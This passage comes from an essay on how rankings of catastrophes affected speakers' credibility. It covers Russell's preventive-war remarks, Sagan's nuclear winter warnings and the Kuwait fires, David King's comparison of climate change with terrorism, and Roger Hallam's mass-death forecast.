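Russell had said earlier in the talk that a strong Western alliance might persuade the Russians not to fight, and Blitz argues that this was the outcome Russell wanted most.

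Russell ranked submission as worse than nuclear war in 1948 and as better in 1958, but he had a different war in mind each time. In 1948 he imagined a war that the West would win and survive. By 1958 both sides had built hydrogen bombs, and he feared a war that could end the species. Even in 1948, in "The Outlook for Mankind", he preferred a Russian victory to a drawn war that left both sides free to prepare for the next one. So he could reverse his advice about submission without much change in his values.

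The newspapers simplified the Westminster talk at once. Reynolds News, a left-wing Sunday paper, ran an editorial calling Russell's ideas worthy only of a caveman, and reported him as saying that Britain must either fight Russia before it got the bomb or lie down and be governed. Russell denied saying this, and Blitz could not find the sentence in the typescript or the printed version of the talk. Two of Russell's biographers, Caroline Moorehead and Ray Monk, nevertheless quoted it as his.

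Nigel Lawson, later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, was a pupil in the audience. More than fifty years afterwards, he recalled that Russell had advocated a nuclear attack on humanitarian grounds. Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, objected that Lawson had forgotten the "if" that made Russell's proposal conditional. Lawson replied that Russell had expected the condition to be met.

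Scholars still disagree about what to call Russell's position. Perkins (1994) describes it as conditional advocacy of preventive war, while Blitz calls it a conditional threat intended to prevent war. Blitz is right that the condition gave the Soviet Union a way to avoid war. But Lawson also had a point, because Russell wrote in "The Outlook for Mankind" that he did not think the Russians could be persuaded and therefore expected a war. An audience can reasonably interpret a threat as a plan when the speaker expects the other side to refuse.

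### The cost to Russell's reputation

Russell's clearest recorded loss of support came from his own political side. In November 1950, after he made similar remarks on an American lecture tour, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn them as incompatible with his presidency. Andrew Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, records that only 50 of the club's 422 members attended the meeting. Russell later resigned as president. In his Nobel Prize lecture that December, he joked that anyone found advocating preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks.

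Official opinion of Russell was more favourable. Hayhurst describes him as well entrenched in the Establishment in these years, when he denounced Stalin and communism in public and in private. The statements that offended socialist students fitted the views of the British and American governments. But by 1958, peace campaigners were glad to have him as president of CND, and anti-communists such as Hook were attacking him. This agrees with the experiments on sacrifice, in which speakers lost trust mostly among people who disagreed with them.

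Russell's denials made matters worse. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". The next year Marseille sent the 1948 letter to the Saturday Review, which printed it beside Russell's reply. In 1959 John Freeman asked him on the BBC whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," he answered (quoted in The Spectator, 1996). He added that he had not advocated a nuclear war. He had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, and he thought it might be necessary to fight if it kept refusing, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

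A reader pointed out that this did not fit Russell's 1953 denial. He replied that he had completely forgotten ever wanting a policy of threats. That was hard to believe, because he had explained the policy accurately in print several times during the 1950s. His biographer Ronald Clark noted that a man might forget one speech but not a long series of articles, and concluded that Russell was trying to hide an embarrassing period. Blitz thinks that years of hostile questions had worn Russell down and that he confused what he had said with what critics said he had said.

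The reversal could damage trust in Russell on other subjects too. In 1962 Christopher Perry, a schoolboy who had refused to join the cadet corps, wrote to Russell about an argument with a naval commander. The commander had told him not to believe anything Russell said, because Russell had advocated war with Russia soon after 1945. We can't tell from one conversation how common this reaction was, but the commander's response resembles the pandemic study, where an unpopular answer to a moral dilemma could lower trust in a leader's advice on other issues.

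Russell answered the charge of inconsistency well in a 1958 article, "Why I Have Changed My Mind," where he said his policy had changed because the weapons had. He had no comparable answer to the charge of dishonesty, and his denials did him more harm than his change of mind, at least among his biographers.

### "Better red than dead"

People often attach the slogan "better red than dead" to Russell, although it leaves out the third alternative he preferred. The earliest political example in Word Histories' *‘better red than dead’* (2018) comes from Ohio's Akron Beacon Journal of 7 July 1958, the same week as the final exchange between Russell and Hook. The newspaper was covering an election in the West German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Its reporter wrote that the Social Democrats, who opposed nuclear weapons for West Germany, had campaigned along lines "sometimes described as" better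 Red than dead.

The wording suggests the phrase was already in circulation. Here an outsider used it to describe a party's campaign. Chancellor Adenauer's Christian Democrats won a clear majority. The reporter thought the recent execution of Imre Nagy, a leader of the 1956 Hungarian uprising, had hurt the Social Democrats, so events in Hungary may have mattered more than the slogan.

"Better dead than red" appeared earlier, but at first it had no connection to nuclear war. In 1930 Time reprinted a sarcastic comment from The Nation that proposed the phrase as an epitaph for workers who starved. The next example in Word Histories is from September 1959, when a woman at a Chicago rally against Nikita Khrushchev's visit declared herself better dead than Red.

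The Oxford English Dictionary found no evidence that the German version of "better dead than red" is older than the English one, although a popular story credits Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, with coining it during the Second World War. Austrian Nazis did chant "better dead than red-white-red" in 1938, but to reject the colours of the Austrian flag. *Better Dead Than Red*, a post on a linguists' mailing list, traces two published accounts of this chant, from 1938 and 1939, both from before Goebbels supposedly coined the phrase.

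Both slogans leave out the probabilities and make the two outcomes look like the only ones, and some writers of the time objected to this. George Kennan, the American diplomat who had proposed containing the Soviet Union, told the New York Times Magazine that it was better to be Red than dead. *Civil Defense* replies that the United States had so far avoided both, and that the task was to keep avoiding them. *Quick and the Dead* (1958), written during the spring of the New Leader exchange, likewise denies that civilisation faced a simple choice of war or surrender and argues for relying more on diplomacy than on arms.

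### What the public preferred

During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1961, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave West Berlin, pollsters asked the public to choose between communist rule and nuclear war. Time reported that in a British Gallup poll 31% chose to be Red, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% gave no answer. The magazine called the question loaded and printed it as "Would you rather be Red than dead?", which was probably its shorthand for a longer question.

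Americans seem to have answered very differently. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit from Cold War Civil Defense, reports that 82% preferred nuclear war to communism in 1961. It doesn't identify the pollster or the question, so the figure is only a rough guide. Other polls suggest a similar contrast. Only one person in eight in the British survey thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war, while 57% of Americans told Gallup in August 1961 that the United States and its allies should fight their way into Berlin if necessary, according to UConn Today's *When the Wall Came Tumbling Down*. However, the Gallup question apparently did not mention nuclear weapons.

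| Poll | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose communist rule | 31% | Not given |
| Would choose nuclear war | 21% | 82% |
| Own chances of living through a nuclear war | 3% "good" | 5% "very good", 37% "just 50-50", 52% "poor" |

The last row helps explain the difference. The American figures come from a Gallup survey taken some months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and 42% of respondents thought they had at least an even chance of surviving a nuclear war, so for them choosing war did not mean choosing death. The British were more pessimistic, though the wording may have differed. Neither poll included a question about human extinction, so neither measured the ranking that Russell and Hook were debating.

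Almost half of the British sample did not choose. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have refused to trade one sacred value for another, as research on such values would predict. Among those who did choose, about 60% agreed with Russell. His ranking was therefore likely to lose him much less trust at home than in the United States.

### Disarmament and the test ban

CND grew out of the response to an argument by the novelist J. B. Priestley, not out of the ranking. In late 1957, Bone writes, Priestley argued that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons for moral, financial and political reasons, and the letters that followed encouraged activists to form a national campaign. Russell attended the planning meetings in December and January. An existing group that opposed nuclear tests agreed to merge with the new campaign.

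CND's main demand was much narrower than the one Hook attacked. If Britain had scrapped its own bombs, the American arsenal would still have faced the Soviet one, so a supporter could want British disarmament without expecting communist rule or being willing to accept it. But Russell had told Alsop that he would accept communist domination if the West had to disarm alone, which made it easier for opponents to treat any unilateral step as surrender.

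Unilateral disarmament came closest to success in October 1960, when the Labour Party's conference narrowly voted for it against the wishes of the party leader, Hugh Gaitskell. The conference reversed the decision a year later, and Britain kept its bombs. Historians usually explain the first vote by the trade unions' large block votes and by the government's cancellation of Blue Streak, the missile meant to carry the British bomb. They attribute the reversal mainly to Gaitskell's supporters, who organised inside the party and won several unions back. The ranking probably gave Gaitskell's side a useful argument, but there is no good evidence that it decided either vote. Russell had resigned as CND's president in 1960 to lead a campaign of civil disobedience, and the quarrel over that campaign also weakened the movement.

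In a treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Historians generally attribute the treaty to public fear of radioactive fallout, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, and the decision to leave out underground tests, which avoided a long dispute over inspections. Lawrence Wittner, a leading historian of the antinuclear movement, gives protesters a large share of the credit. Russell had campaigned against tests for years, so his wider work may have helped.

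Russell's ranking of communist rule above extinction probably did little to help the treaty. It required both sides to stop the same tests and let them keep all their weapons, so a person who agreed with Hook could support the ban. Fallout was also a present harm that people could see. Scientists were finding radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth, so parents could want the tests stopped without having a view on the survival of the species.

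*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes widespread relief among Americans who had lived with intense nuclear fear for more than a decade. Activism then declined sharply, although testing continued underground and the arsenals kept growing.

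## Carl Sagan's warning that nuclear war could end the species

Public fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, and in 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan gave people a new reason for it. Sagan had presented the television series Cosmos and was probably the best-known scientist in the United States. He warned of a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight for months. The land would cool, and harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

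The idea began with Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who studied the atmospheric effects of nuclear war for a Swedish environmental journal in 1982. They expected damage to the ozone layer but found that smoke could be the bigger problem. Sagan, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack then calculated how much the smoke would cool the ground. People call the five TTAPS, from their initials.

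### The arithmetic of extinction

Some people had argued that killing everyone on Earth would be only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the journal Foreign Affairs, replied that this leaves out everyone who would never be born. He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live about 100 years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. With a population of about 5 billion, his figures work out like this:

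- Ten million years contain 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years.
- 100,000 lifetimes × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people still to come.
- 500 trillion ÷ 500 million deaths in a "modest" nuclear war = 1 million.

By this measure, extinction would be a million times worse than the smaller war. That ratio depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. If something else would end the species within 10,000 years, the ratio falls to 1,000. For someone who gives no weight to unborn people, it is about ten. Sagan also mentioned losses that he didn't try to count, such as culture and science.

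Bertrand Russell had compared extinction with communist rule and said which he would accept. Sagan did not ask anyone to accept the smaller war, but his arithmetic could support alarming trades. If extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills 500 million people, then cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth as much as preventing a war that would certainly kill that many. An opponent could have asked whether Sagan would therefore risk such a war to make extinction slightly less likely.

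Sagan came near this question when he discussed small, accurate warheads that burrow underground before exploding. They would start few fires, and he agreed that a world with only a few of them would be much safer from climatic catastrophe. But he thought they would also be ideal for a surprise attack, and that enough older weapons would remain during the changeover to cause a nuclear winter. He was willing to consider them only after both sides had made deep cuts in their arsenals.

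Sagan's main remedy was to reduce the world's arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that level very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then had about 18,000 strategic warheads, and he called for a cut of more than 90%. He believed about a thousand warheads would still deter an attack. He also argued that a large first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the cold would reach the attacker.

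Sagan gave no probability of extinction. He wrote that nobody could know the worst would happen, but that it was wise to consider it when its probability was "not extremely small". His case for smaller arsenals didn't depend on extinction, since a famine that killed a billion people would be reason enough. Ranking extinction above other catastrophes raised the stakes, but it tied his proposal to the claim that was hardest to prove.

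### Publicity before publication

Almost 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. The public heard about them on 30 October, when Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, printed Sagan's article *Nuclear Winter* (1983). According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, more than 10 million Americans received the issue, with a question on its cover about whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. Sagan also wrote in the article that there were far more weapons than deterrence could plausibly require.

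A conference in Washington began the next day, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. The TTAPS paper did not appear in Science until 23 December, alongside a paper on biological effects by Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and 18 others. By then Sagan had appeared on ABC after the broadcast of The Day After, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Retro Report shows him comparing the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, each worried about who has more matches.

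The organisers of the Washington conference kept policy off the programme. *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) describes how hard this was. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a first strike would amount to suicide, Sagan said this was a policy question, then answered it by talking about "Nation A" and "Nation B". Martin thinks that keeping policy separate from the science protected the scientists' authority, since they had no special standing as military strategists.

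Many scientists supported the basic finding. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called nuclear winter a clear possibility, and an international review involving hundreds of scientists concluded in 1985 that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it. The American Physical Society gave an award to Crutzen, Birks and the TTAPS team.

Others objected to how Sagan and his colleagues had presented it. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), called it "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public". Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, complained in Nature of a lack of scientific integrity. Rathjens was familiar with the work, as Sagan had thanked him in Foreign Affairs among the people who had discussed or reviewed a draft.

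The extinction claim was the weakest part of the scientific case. The biologists wrote only that they could not exclude extinction. Martin found that they raised the possibility in their summary and conclusion without explaining how everyone would die. He suggested Tasmania as a counterexample, because it is a southern hemisphere island with hydroelectric power and plenty of sheep. The biologists also based their assessment on a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the main TTAPS case.

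### "Nuclear autumn" and the attack by Russell Seitz

The one-dimensional TTAPS model followed smoke up and down but not across the globe. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists who had worked on the subject from early on, used a three-dimensional model that included the warming effect of the oceans. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they found much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn, and judged the apocalyptic outcomes extremely unlikely. They also doubted that there was a sharp threshold, which Sagan's remedy depended on.

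Newspapers and opponents often treated Thompson and Schneider's work as a refutation, but Skeptoid points out that the two differed from TTAPS about the degree of cooling and did not dismiss the danger. Sagan had partly anticipated them. In 1983 he wrote that global air movement might reduce the cooling by about 30%, and that a fall of only 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. These points defend his warning about famine well, but do much less to support his warning about extinction.

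In 1990 the TTAPS team published its own reappraisal, predicting less severe cooling. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites the New York Times headline, "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back."

Russell Seitz, a physicist then associated with Harvard, accused the TTAPS scientists of putting politics before science. The Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, partly funded his long article in The National Interest, according to bleu255's *1986 The National Interest fall issue with Russell Seitz*. A shorter version, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986), ran in the Wall Street Journal. It opened by quoting Sagan's statement in Foreign Affairs that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence".

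Seitz also quoted famous physicists who supposedly held the theory in contempt, and Martin wrote to ask them. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called it humbug. Freeman Dyson did not believe he had made the remark Seitz attributed to him but couldn't prove it, and Richard Feynman could not remember. Victor Weisskopf said he might have called the science "unreliable", but not "terrible".

Sagan and his co-authors replied in the Wall Street Journal that other scientists had reviewed their work and that later studies had confirmed it. They also attacked Seitz's credentials. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper, but Martin found that both claims were wrong. The reply hardly addressed the charge of political motives, although Sagan had openly campaigned for disarmament. Seitz and Rathjens both accused the scientists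 of misleading the public, which fits the prediction that trust in a speaker's motives suffers more than belief in their expertise.

### The Kuwait oil fires

Sagan's expertise came into question in 1991. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened to set fire to its oil wells. On 22 January, after the first fires, Sagan told viewers of ABC's Nightline that the effects would be very similar to those of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, whose 1815 eruption caused crop failures in Europe and North America the next year. He said that serious suffering "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia (quoted in Zimmer, 1992).

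Sagan was more careful in print. In *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), published in the Los Angeles Times eight days later, he wrote that smoke might cover 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere and endanger the food supply of hundreds of millions of people. He added that nobody could be certain of this, but that it was likely enough to affect both sides' war plans.

Other scientists, at the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, predicted only small effects on global temperatures, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*. Michael MacCracken of Livermore compared the worst plausible smoke cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. Iraqi forces eventually set more than 600 wells on fire, and the forecasts of smaller effects proved more accurate.

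| | What Sagan and Turco expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the smoke | Possibly just below the stratosphere | No more than three or four miles |
| Colour | Black, so sunlight would heat it and make it rise | About half as dark as expected |
| Contact with water | Most soot would stay out of the rain | Soot mixed with water and probably washed out quickly |
| Asian monsoon | Might fail | Did not fail |

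The Gulf did become darker and colder. Bakan (1991), in *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait*, calculated that temperatures there would fall by about 4°C and that the Indian monsoon would not weaken. Firefighters put out the last well in November, far sooner than some early estimates of three years.

The Kuwait fires produced less than 1% of the smoke of a full nuclear war, so they could not test the whole theory. They did test some of its assumptions about how dark smoke is and how high it rises, and scientists had to revise those. The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) said the fires did not prove nuclear winter wrong. But it also reported that Sagan's article had presented them as a possible demonstration of nuclear winter, a term he had not used in that article. Before the worst of the fires, Stars and Stripes (1991) had reported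 that the disruption would be far less serious than a nuclear winter.

Opponents have used the failed forecast ever since. The physicist S. Fred Singer, who debated Sagan on Nightline, cited the fires in an Independent Institute article that called nuclear winter politics disguised as science. In 2018, 27 years after the war, American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* used them to attack Sagan and to argue against trusting climate models.

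In a list of his own errors in *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan wrote, "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations." Turco blamed television, where qualifications get lost and a scientist "get[s] saddled with one prediction". Both explanations seem right, though Sagan had enough experience of television to know that this happens.

It is hard to say how much the warning hurt Sagan's credibility. Members of the National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him in 1992, but many had long disliked his celebrity, and two years later the Academy gave him a medal for public service. His books continued to sell well. His credibility seems to have suffered most among some fellow scientists and among conservatives who already opposed his politics.

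### Influence on Soviet and American leaders

Much of the evidence that nuclear winter influenced leaders comes from later recollections. In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that models made by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Soviet scientists on arms control, recalls in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* that Evgeny Velikhov was in Gorbachev's brain trust. Velikhov had helped organise the Soviet research on nuclear winter, so the findings could reach Gorbachev through him.

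Such memories can make a cause look more important than it was. Gorbachev had other reasons to want disarmament, including the cost of the arms race, and saying that science had persuaded him would have flattered both him and his audience. MacCracken told Retro Report that the predictions had become milder before the superpowers signed their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Western critics also complained that Soviet officials used the theory as propaganda while Soviet scientists contributed little new data.

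Documents from the time show that American officials took the theory of nuclear winter seriously. A declassified internal study, described in a National Security Archive text reposted by ohomen171 (2024), considered cooling of up to 30°C over land. President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter and the year without a summer in a February 1985 interview with the New York Times. But he had been saying since 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, so Sagan probably reinforced a view Reagan already held.

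The documents do not show American officials accepting Sagan's remedy. The Defense Department told Congress in March 1985 that nuclear winter was a serious possibility and concluded that the United States should prevent war by staying strong. Martin reports that the Australian government likewise used nuclear winter to defend its alliance with the United States. A government could therefore agree that the catastrophe would be terrible yet keep its existing policy. Energy Skeptic carries a later assessment that nuclear winter theory has had little or no effect on American nuclear strategy.

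The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly after the end of the Cold War. The total is still several times the upper end of Sagan's threshold. His warning may have helped Gorbachev argue for cuts, but the evidence is too weak to credit it with a particular treaty.

### An experiment on support for retaliation

Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), tested whether learning about nuclear winter changes what people want their governments to do. In early 2023, he surveyed about 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States. A randomly chosen half in each country looked at infographics about nuclear winter for a minute. Everyone then read a fictional news report of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether the West should retaliate with nuclear weapons.

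*Risk of nuclear winter underestimated by most people* reports that fewer than one in five respondents in either the United States or Britain favoured retaliation to begin with. In the United States, 20.7% of men and 14.1% of women favoured it, compared with 24.4% of men and 16.1% of women in Britain.

Support was 16% lower in the American group that saw the infographics and 13% lower in the British one. These are relative reductions, so the actual differences were only about three percentage points. With roughly 750 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size in one country, but similar results in two countries make a real effect more likely. Ingram found larger relative reductions among American Democrats (36%) and British Conservatives (33%), whose parties were then in power. Those groups were smaller, though, and comparing many groups usually turns up a few large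 differences by chance.

The infographics also gave the number of people the explosions would kill directly, so it is unclear how much of any change was due to nuclear winter. However, CSER's *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023) notes that participants learned scientists still disagreed about the scale of the effects. If the reduction is real, admitting uncertainty did not cancel it, and Sagan might have lost little by admitting more in 1991. Ingram did not measure trust in a speaker or ask people to compare extinction with a smaller war.

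### The science since Sagan

Newer climate models have revived the warning about famine. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires after a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than other groups had assumed. Sagan had misjudged how high smoke would rise in Kuwait, where he thought sunlight might heat it and lift it into the stratosphere. But smoke from large forest fires in Canada in 2017 did rise this way.

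Congress asked for an official assessment in 2021. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), published that June, examines how explosions and fires lead to smoke and then affect climate, crops and society. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage and recommended that American agencies fund several groups to run their models on the same cases and compare the results. It considered four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange, but left out radioactive fallout. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

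Few researchers now expect even a large nuclear war to kill everyone. Xia estimates that billions of people would survive, so if they could eventually rebuild, such a war would be closer in Sagan's arithmetic to the "modest" wars than to extinction. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to spend less time on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. But for anyone who accepts Sagan's ranking, the extreme cases matter most, because even a very small chance of extinction could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

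## Climate change ranked above terrorism and compared with the Holocaust

Carl Sagan compared one nuclear war with another, but two later speakers compared climate change with different kinds of danger. In 2004 David King, a Cambridge chemist who was the British government's chief scientific adviser, called climate change a more serious threat than terrorism. He annoyed two governments but kept his job. In 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion (XR), said climate change would kill six billion people. Three months later, trying to convey how bad that would be, he described the Holocaust as almost a normal event in history. He lost his German publisher, and XR denounced him.

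### David King's comparison with terrorism

King made the comparison in a short article for the American journal Science on 9 January 2004. In one sentence he called climate change the most severe problem of the day, "more serious even than the threat of terrorism". The rest of the article covered the evidence for warming, the risk of floods in Britain and his proposed remedy, which was for developed countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 60% by about 2050. He also criticised President George W. Bush's administration for rejecting the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set emissions targets. The ranking was mild, since King gave no probabilities and did not ask anyone to put up with more terrorism.

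King's comparison still caused trouble in Washington, less than three years after the attacks of September 2001. Cordon (2024), in *US fury at chief scientist’s ‘dig’ at George Bush’s ‘war on terror’*, described the British government's files on the affair. Jim Connaughton, a White House adviser on the environment, told the British embassy that the comparison was "deeply unhelpful" and that colleagues were asking why they worked with Britain on climate at all. Tony Brenton, the diplomat who took the complaint, suspected Connaughton of exaggerating the outrage but agreed that the comparison was bound to be badly received. In London, Vicki Bakhshi warned Prime Minister Tony Blair that King would now look like "something of an extremist" to the Americans, which could make him less effective. She blamed both the comparison and his blunt criticism of American policy, and nobody can now separate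 their effects.

Blair tried to avoid saying whether climate change or terrorism was the greater threat. On 3 February he told a committee of MPs that both were critically urgent and that ranking them could become "a rather cerebral debate", according to The Independent's *How chief scientist attracted heat from No 10*. A week later his principal private secretary, Ivan Rogers, told King to refuse interviews with British and American newspapers and with the BBC's Today programme. *Scientist 'gagged' by No 10 after warning of global warming threat* (Connor, 2004) quoted Rogers as saying that interviews might produce "a sterile argument about whether or not climate change is a greater risk", which would not help Britain prepare to chair the G8 group of rich countries in 2005. King also received 136 practice questions with model answers. If a reporter asked whether climate change or terrorism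 killed more people, he was to reply that the threats were "intrinsically different".

The plan failed when a freelance journalist found a computer disk containing the memo in the press room of a scientific conference in Seattle. The newspapers now had a story about a muzzled scientist, and King gained some allies. Hans Blix, the former United Nations weapons inspector, said that the environment was at least as important a threat as terrorism. Lovelock (2004), a scientist known for the idea that the Earth regulates itself like a living thing, thought King might even have understated the danger. King was also saying something his employer didn't want to hear, and in the experiments on persuasion, speakers who argue against their own interests seem more sincere.

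King repeated the claim to a House of Lords committee on 11 March, as Leapman (2004) reported in *We Face Climate Disaster*. That morning, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Ranking one's own cause above an unrelated danger is risky because the other danger may strike at any moment, and the speaker will then seem to be belittling its victims.

David Dickson, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net the following week, agreed with King about the climate but thought the comparison misguided. King's job was to give impartial advice, and Dickson worried that the position lent scientific authority to a personal judgement. He thought "intrinsically different" was a good answer.

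Part of the comparison is factual, however. King told Today that he had based it on deaths that had already occurred. The European heatwave of 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France alone, while the September 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000. But a severe heatwave might have happened without any warming. Later in 2004, Peter Stott and two colleagues estimated in Nature that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a hot summer. If the risk doubled, half of it was due to people. Half of the French deaths is 7,500, more than twice the toll of the September 2001 attacks. A person could accept this arithmetic and still rank terrorism higher, because terrorists kill deliberately and might have obtained far worse weapons.

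Others accepted that climate change was dangerous but disputed the remedy. Indur Goklany of the US Department of the Interior wrote to Science that governments would do more good by spending money on existing problems such as malaria, hunger and flooding.

There is little sign that the ranking either helped or harmed British climate policy. On the day of the Lords hearing, Blair said in a written answer, recorded by Hansard (2004), that the government shared King's view that the evidence for man-made climate change was convincing. He did not mention terrorism. The government had already adopted the 60% target in 2003. Blair later made climate change one of the two main subjects of Britain's G8 presidency, and in 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost without opposition. The act required a cut of 80% by 2050. A long campaign by Friends of the Earth and a Treasury review by the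 economist Nicholas Stern are much more clearly connected to that law. King's ranking can hardly explain why the United States stayed out of Kyoto, since Bush had already rejected the treaty in 2001.

King remained chief scientific adviser until the end of 2007. In an interview carried by Katrina Media, he said he "absolutely" stood by the statement and that advising the government on terrorism was also an important part of his job. No pollster seems to have asked the British public whether the comparison changed their opinion of him.

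### Kotcher's test of six statements

Inside the government, King argued for a more controversial remedy, new nuclear power stations. According to IEMA's *I pushed Blair's nuclear button* (2018), John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, believed in 2003 that ministers had agreed to rule them out. King told him that he still didn't think Britain could cut its carbon emissions without them. The government came to agree and formally backed new stations in 2008. Lovelock was also arguing for nuclear power when he defended King.

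Nuclear power was also the one remedy that cost a scientist trust in an experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University in Virginia, published in 2017. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes the sample as 1,235 Americans, representative of the country. They read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him, as one of the researchers explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Different people saw different posts, in which Wilson did one of six things:

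- reported a recent scientific finding
- described the risks and effects of climate change
- set out the pros and cons of several policies
- urged people to act, without saying how
- recommended limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations
- recommended building more nuclear power stations

Participants found Wilson about equally credible after each of the first five posts and less credible after the sixth. Even the sixth post did not reduce their trust in climate scientists in general. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, about 200 people saw each post, enough to detect a fairly large loss of trust but not necessarily a small one.

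These results suggest that the public doesn't mind advocacy as such. Beall and colleagues later had a Dr Wilson argue for other causes and also found that the effect depended on the particular remedy. We cannot tell from Kotcher's experiment why nuclear power was different. Respondents may have disliked nuclear power or thought that a climate scientist was unqualified to recommend it.

Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned that scientists should not take them as "a green light" to say anything they like, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). Wilson never ranked his subject above terrorism, and no opponent answered him. Kotcher also did not ask other scientists what they thought. *Advocacy* distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from that with other scientists, and King could have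 kept the first while losing some of the second. He had introduced his ranking with "In my view". *Narratives of hope and concern?* noted in 2025 that researchers still know little about how adding personal views and feelings affects climate scientists' credibility.

Joining a protest is a stronger form of advocacy than a Facebook post. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, described such protests to 2,856 Americans. Support for oil and gas drilling did not fall when an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, contrary to their prediction. A scientist's reputation may help a campaign less than campaigners hope.

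Many Americans also doubt climate scientists' motives even before the scientists recommend anything. *There is not one public*, published in July 2026, cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of American adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time, and 32% thought the best available science did. A scientist who calls climate change worse than terrorism may simply confirm the doubters' suspicions.

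### Roger Hallam's forecasts of mass death

Hallam was an activist and former organic farmer who had studied civil disobedience, and he relied on the authority of other people's science. On the BBC's HARDtalk on 17 August 2019, he predicted the "slaughter, death and starvation of six billion people this century" and said that the science predicted this (BBC World News, 2019).

Four scientists assessed the claim for Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*, and none agreed that science predicted six billion deaths. Amber Kerr, who studies agriculture at the University of California, Davis, found it hard to imagine more than tens of millions of deaths from hunger, or at most the low hundreds of millions. Even 300 million would be a twentieth of Hallam's figure. Patrick Brown of San Jose State University explained one way people exaggerate the danger. Most of the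 alarming forecasts are about yield, the amount of food grown on a given area, and they compare it with what the yield would have been without climate change. Farmers can respond to lower yields by planting more land. If yields fell by 10% and farmers planted 10% more land, they would still produce 99% as much food (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99).

Peter Kalmus, a data scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, partly defended Hallam. He couldn't see how anyone could confidently rule out six billion deaths, especially if climate change led to nuclear war, and he thought listeners might reasonably take the number as an illustration of the worst case. He judged the claim impossible to rate. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution for Science called it incorrect. Hallam could have defended six billion deaths as a possibility, but he presented them as an established forecast. Sagan later admitted making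 a similar mistake, on a far smaller scale, about the Kuwait fires.

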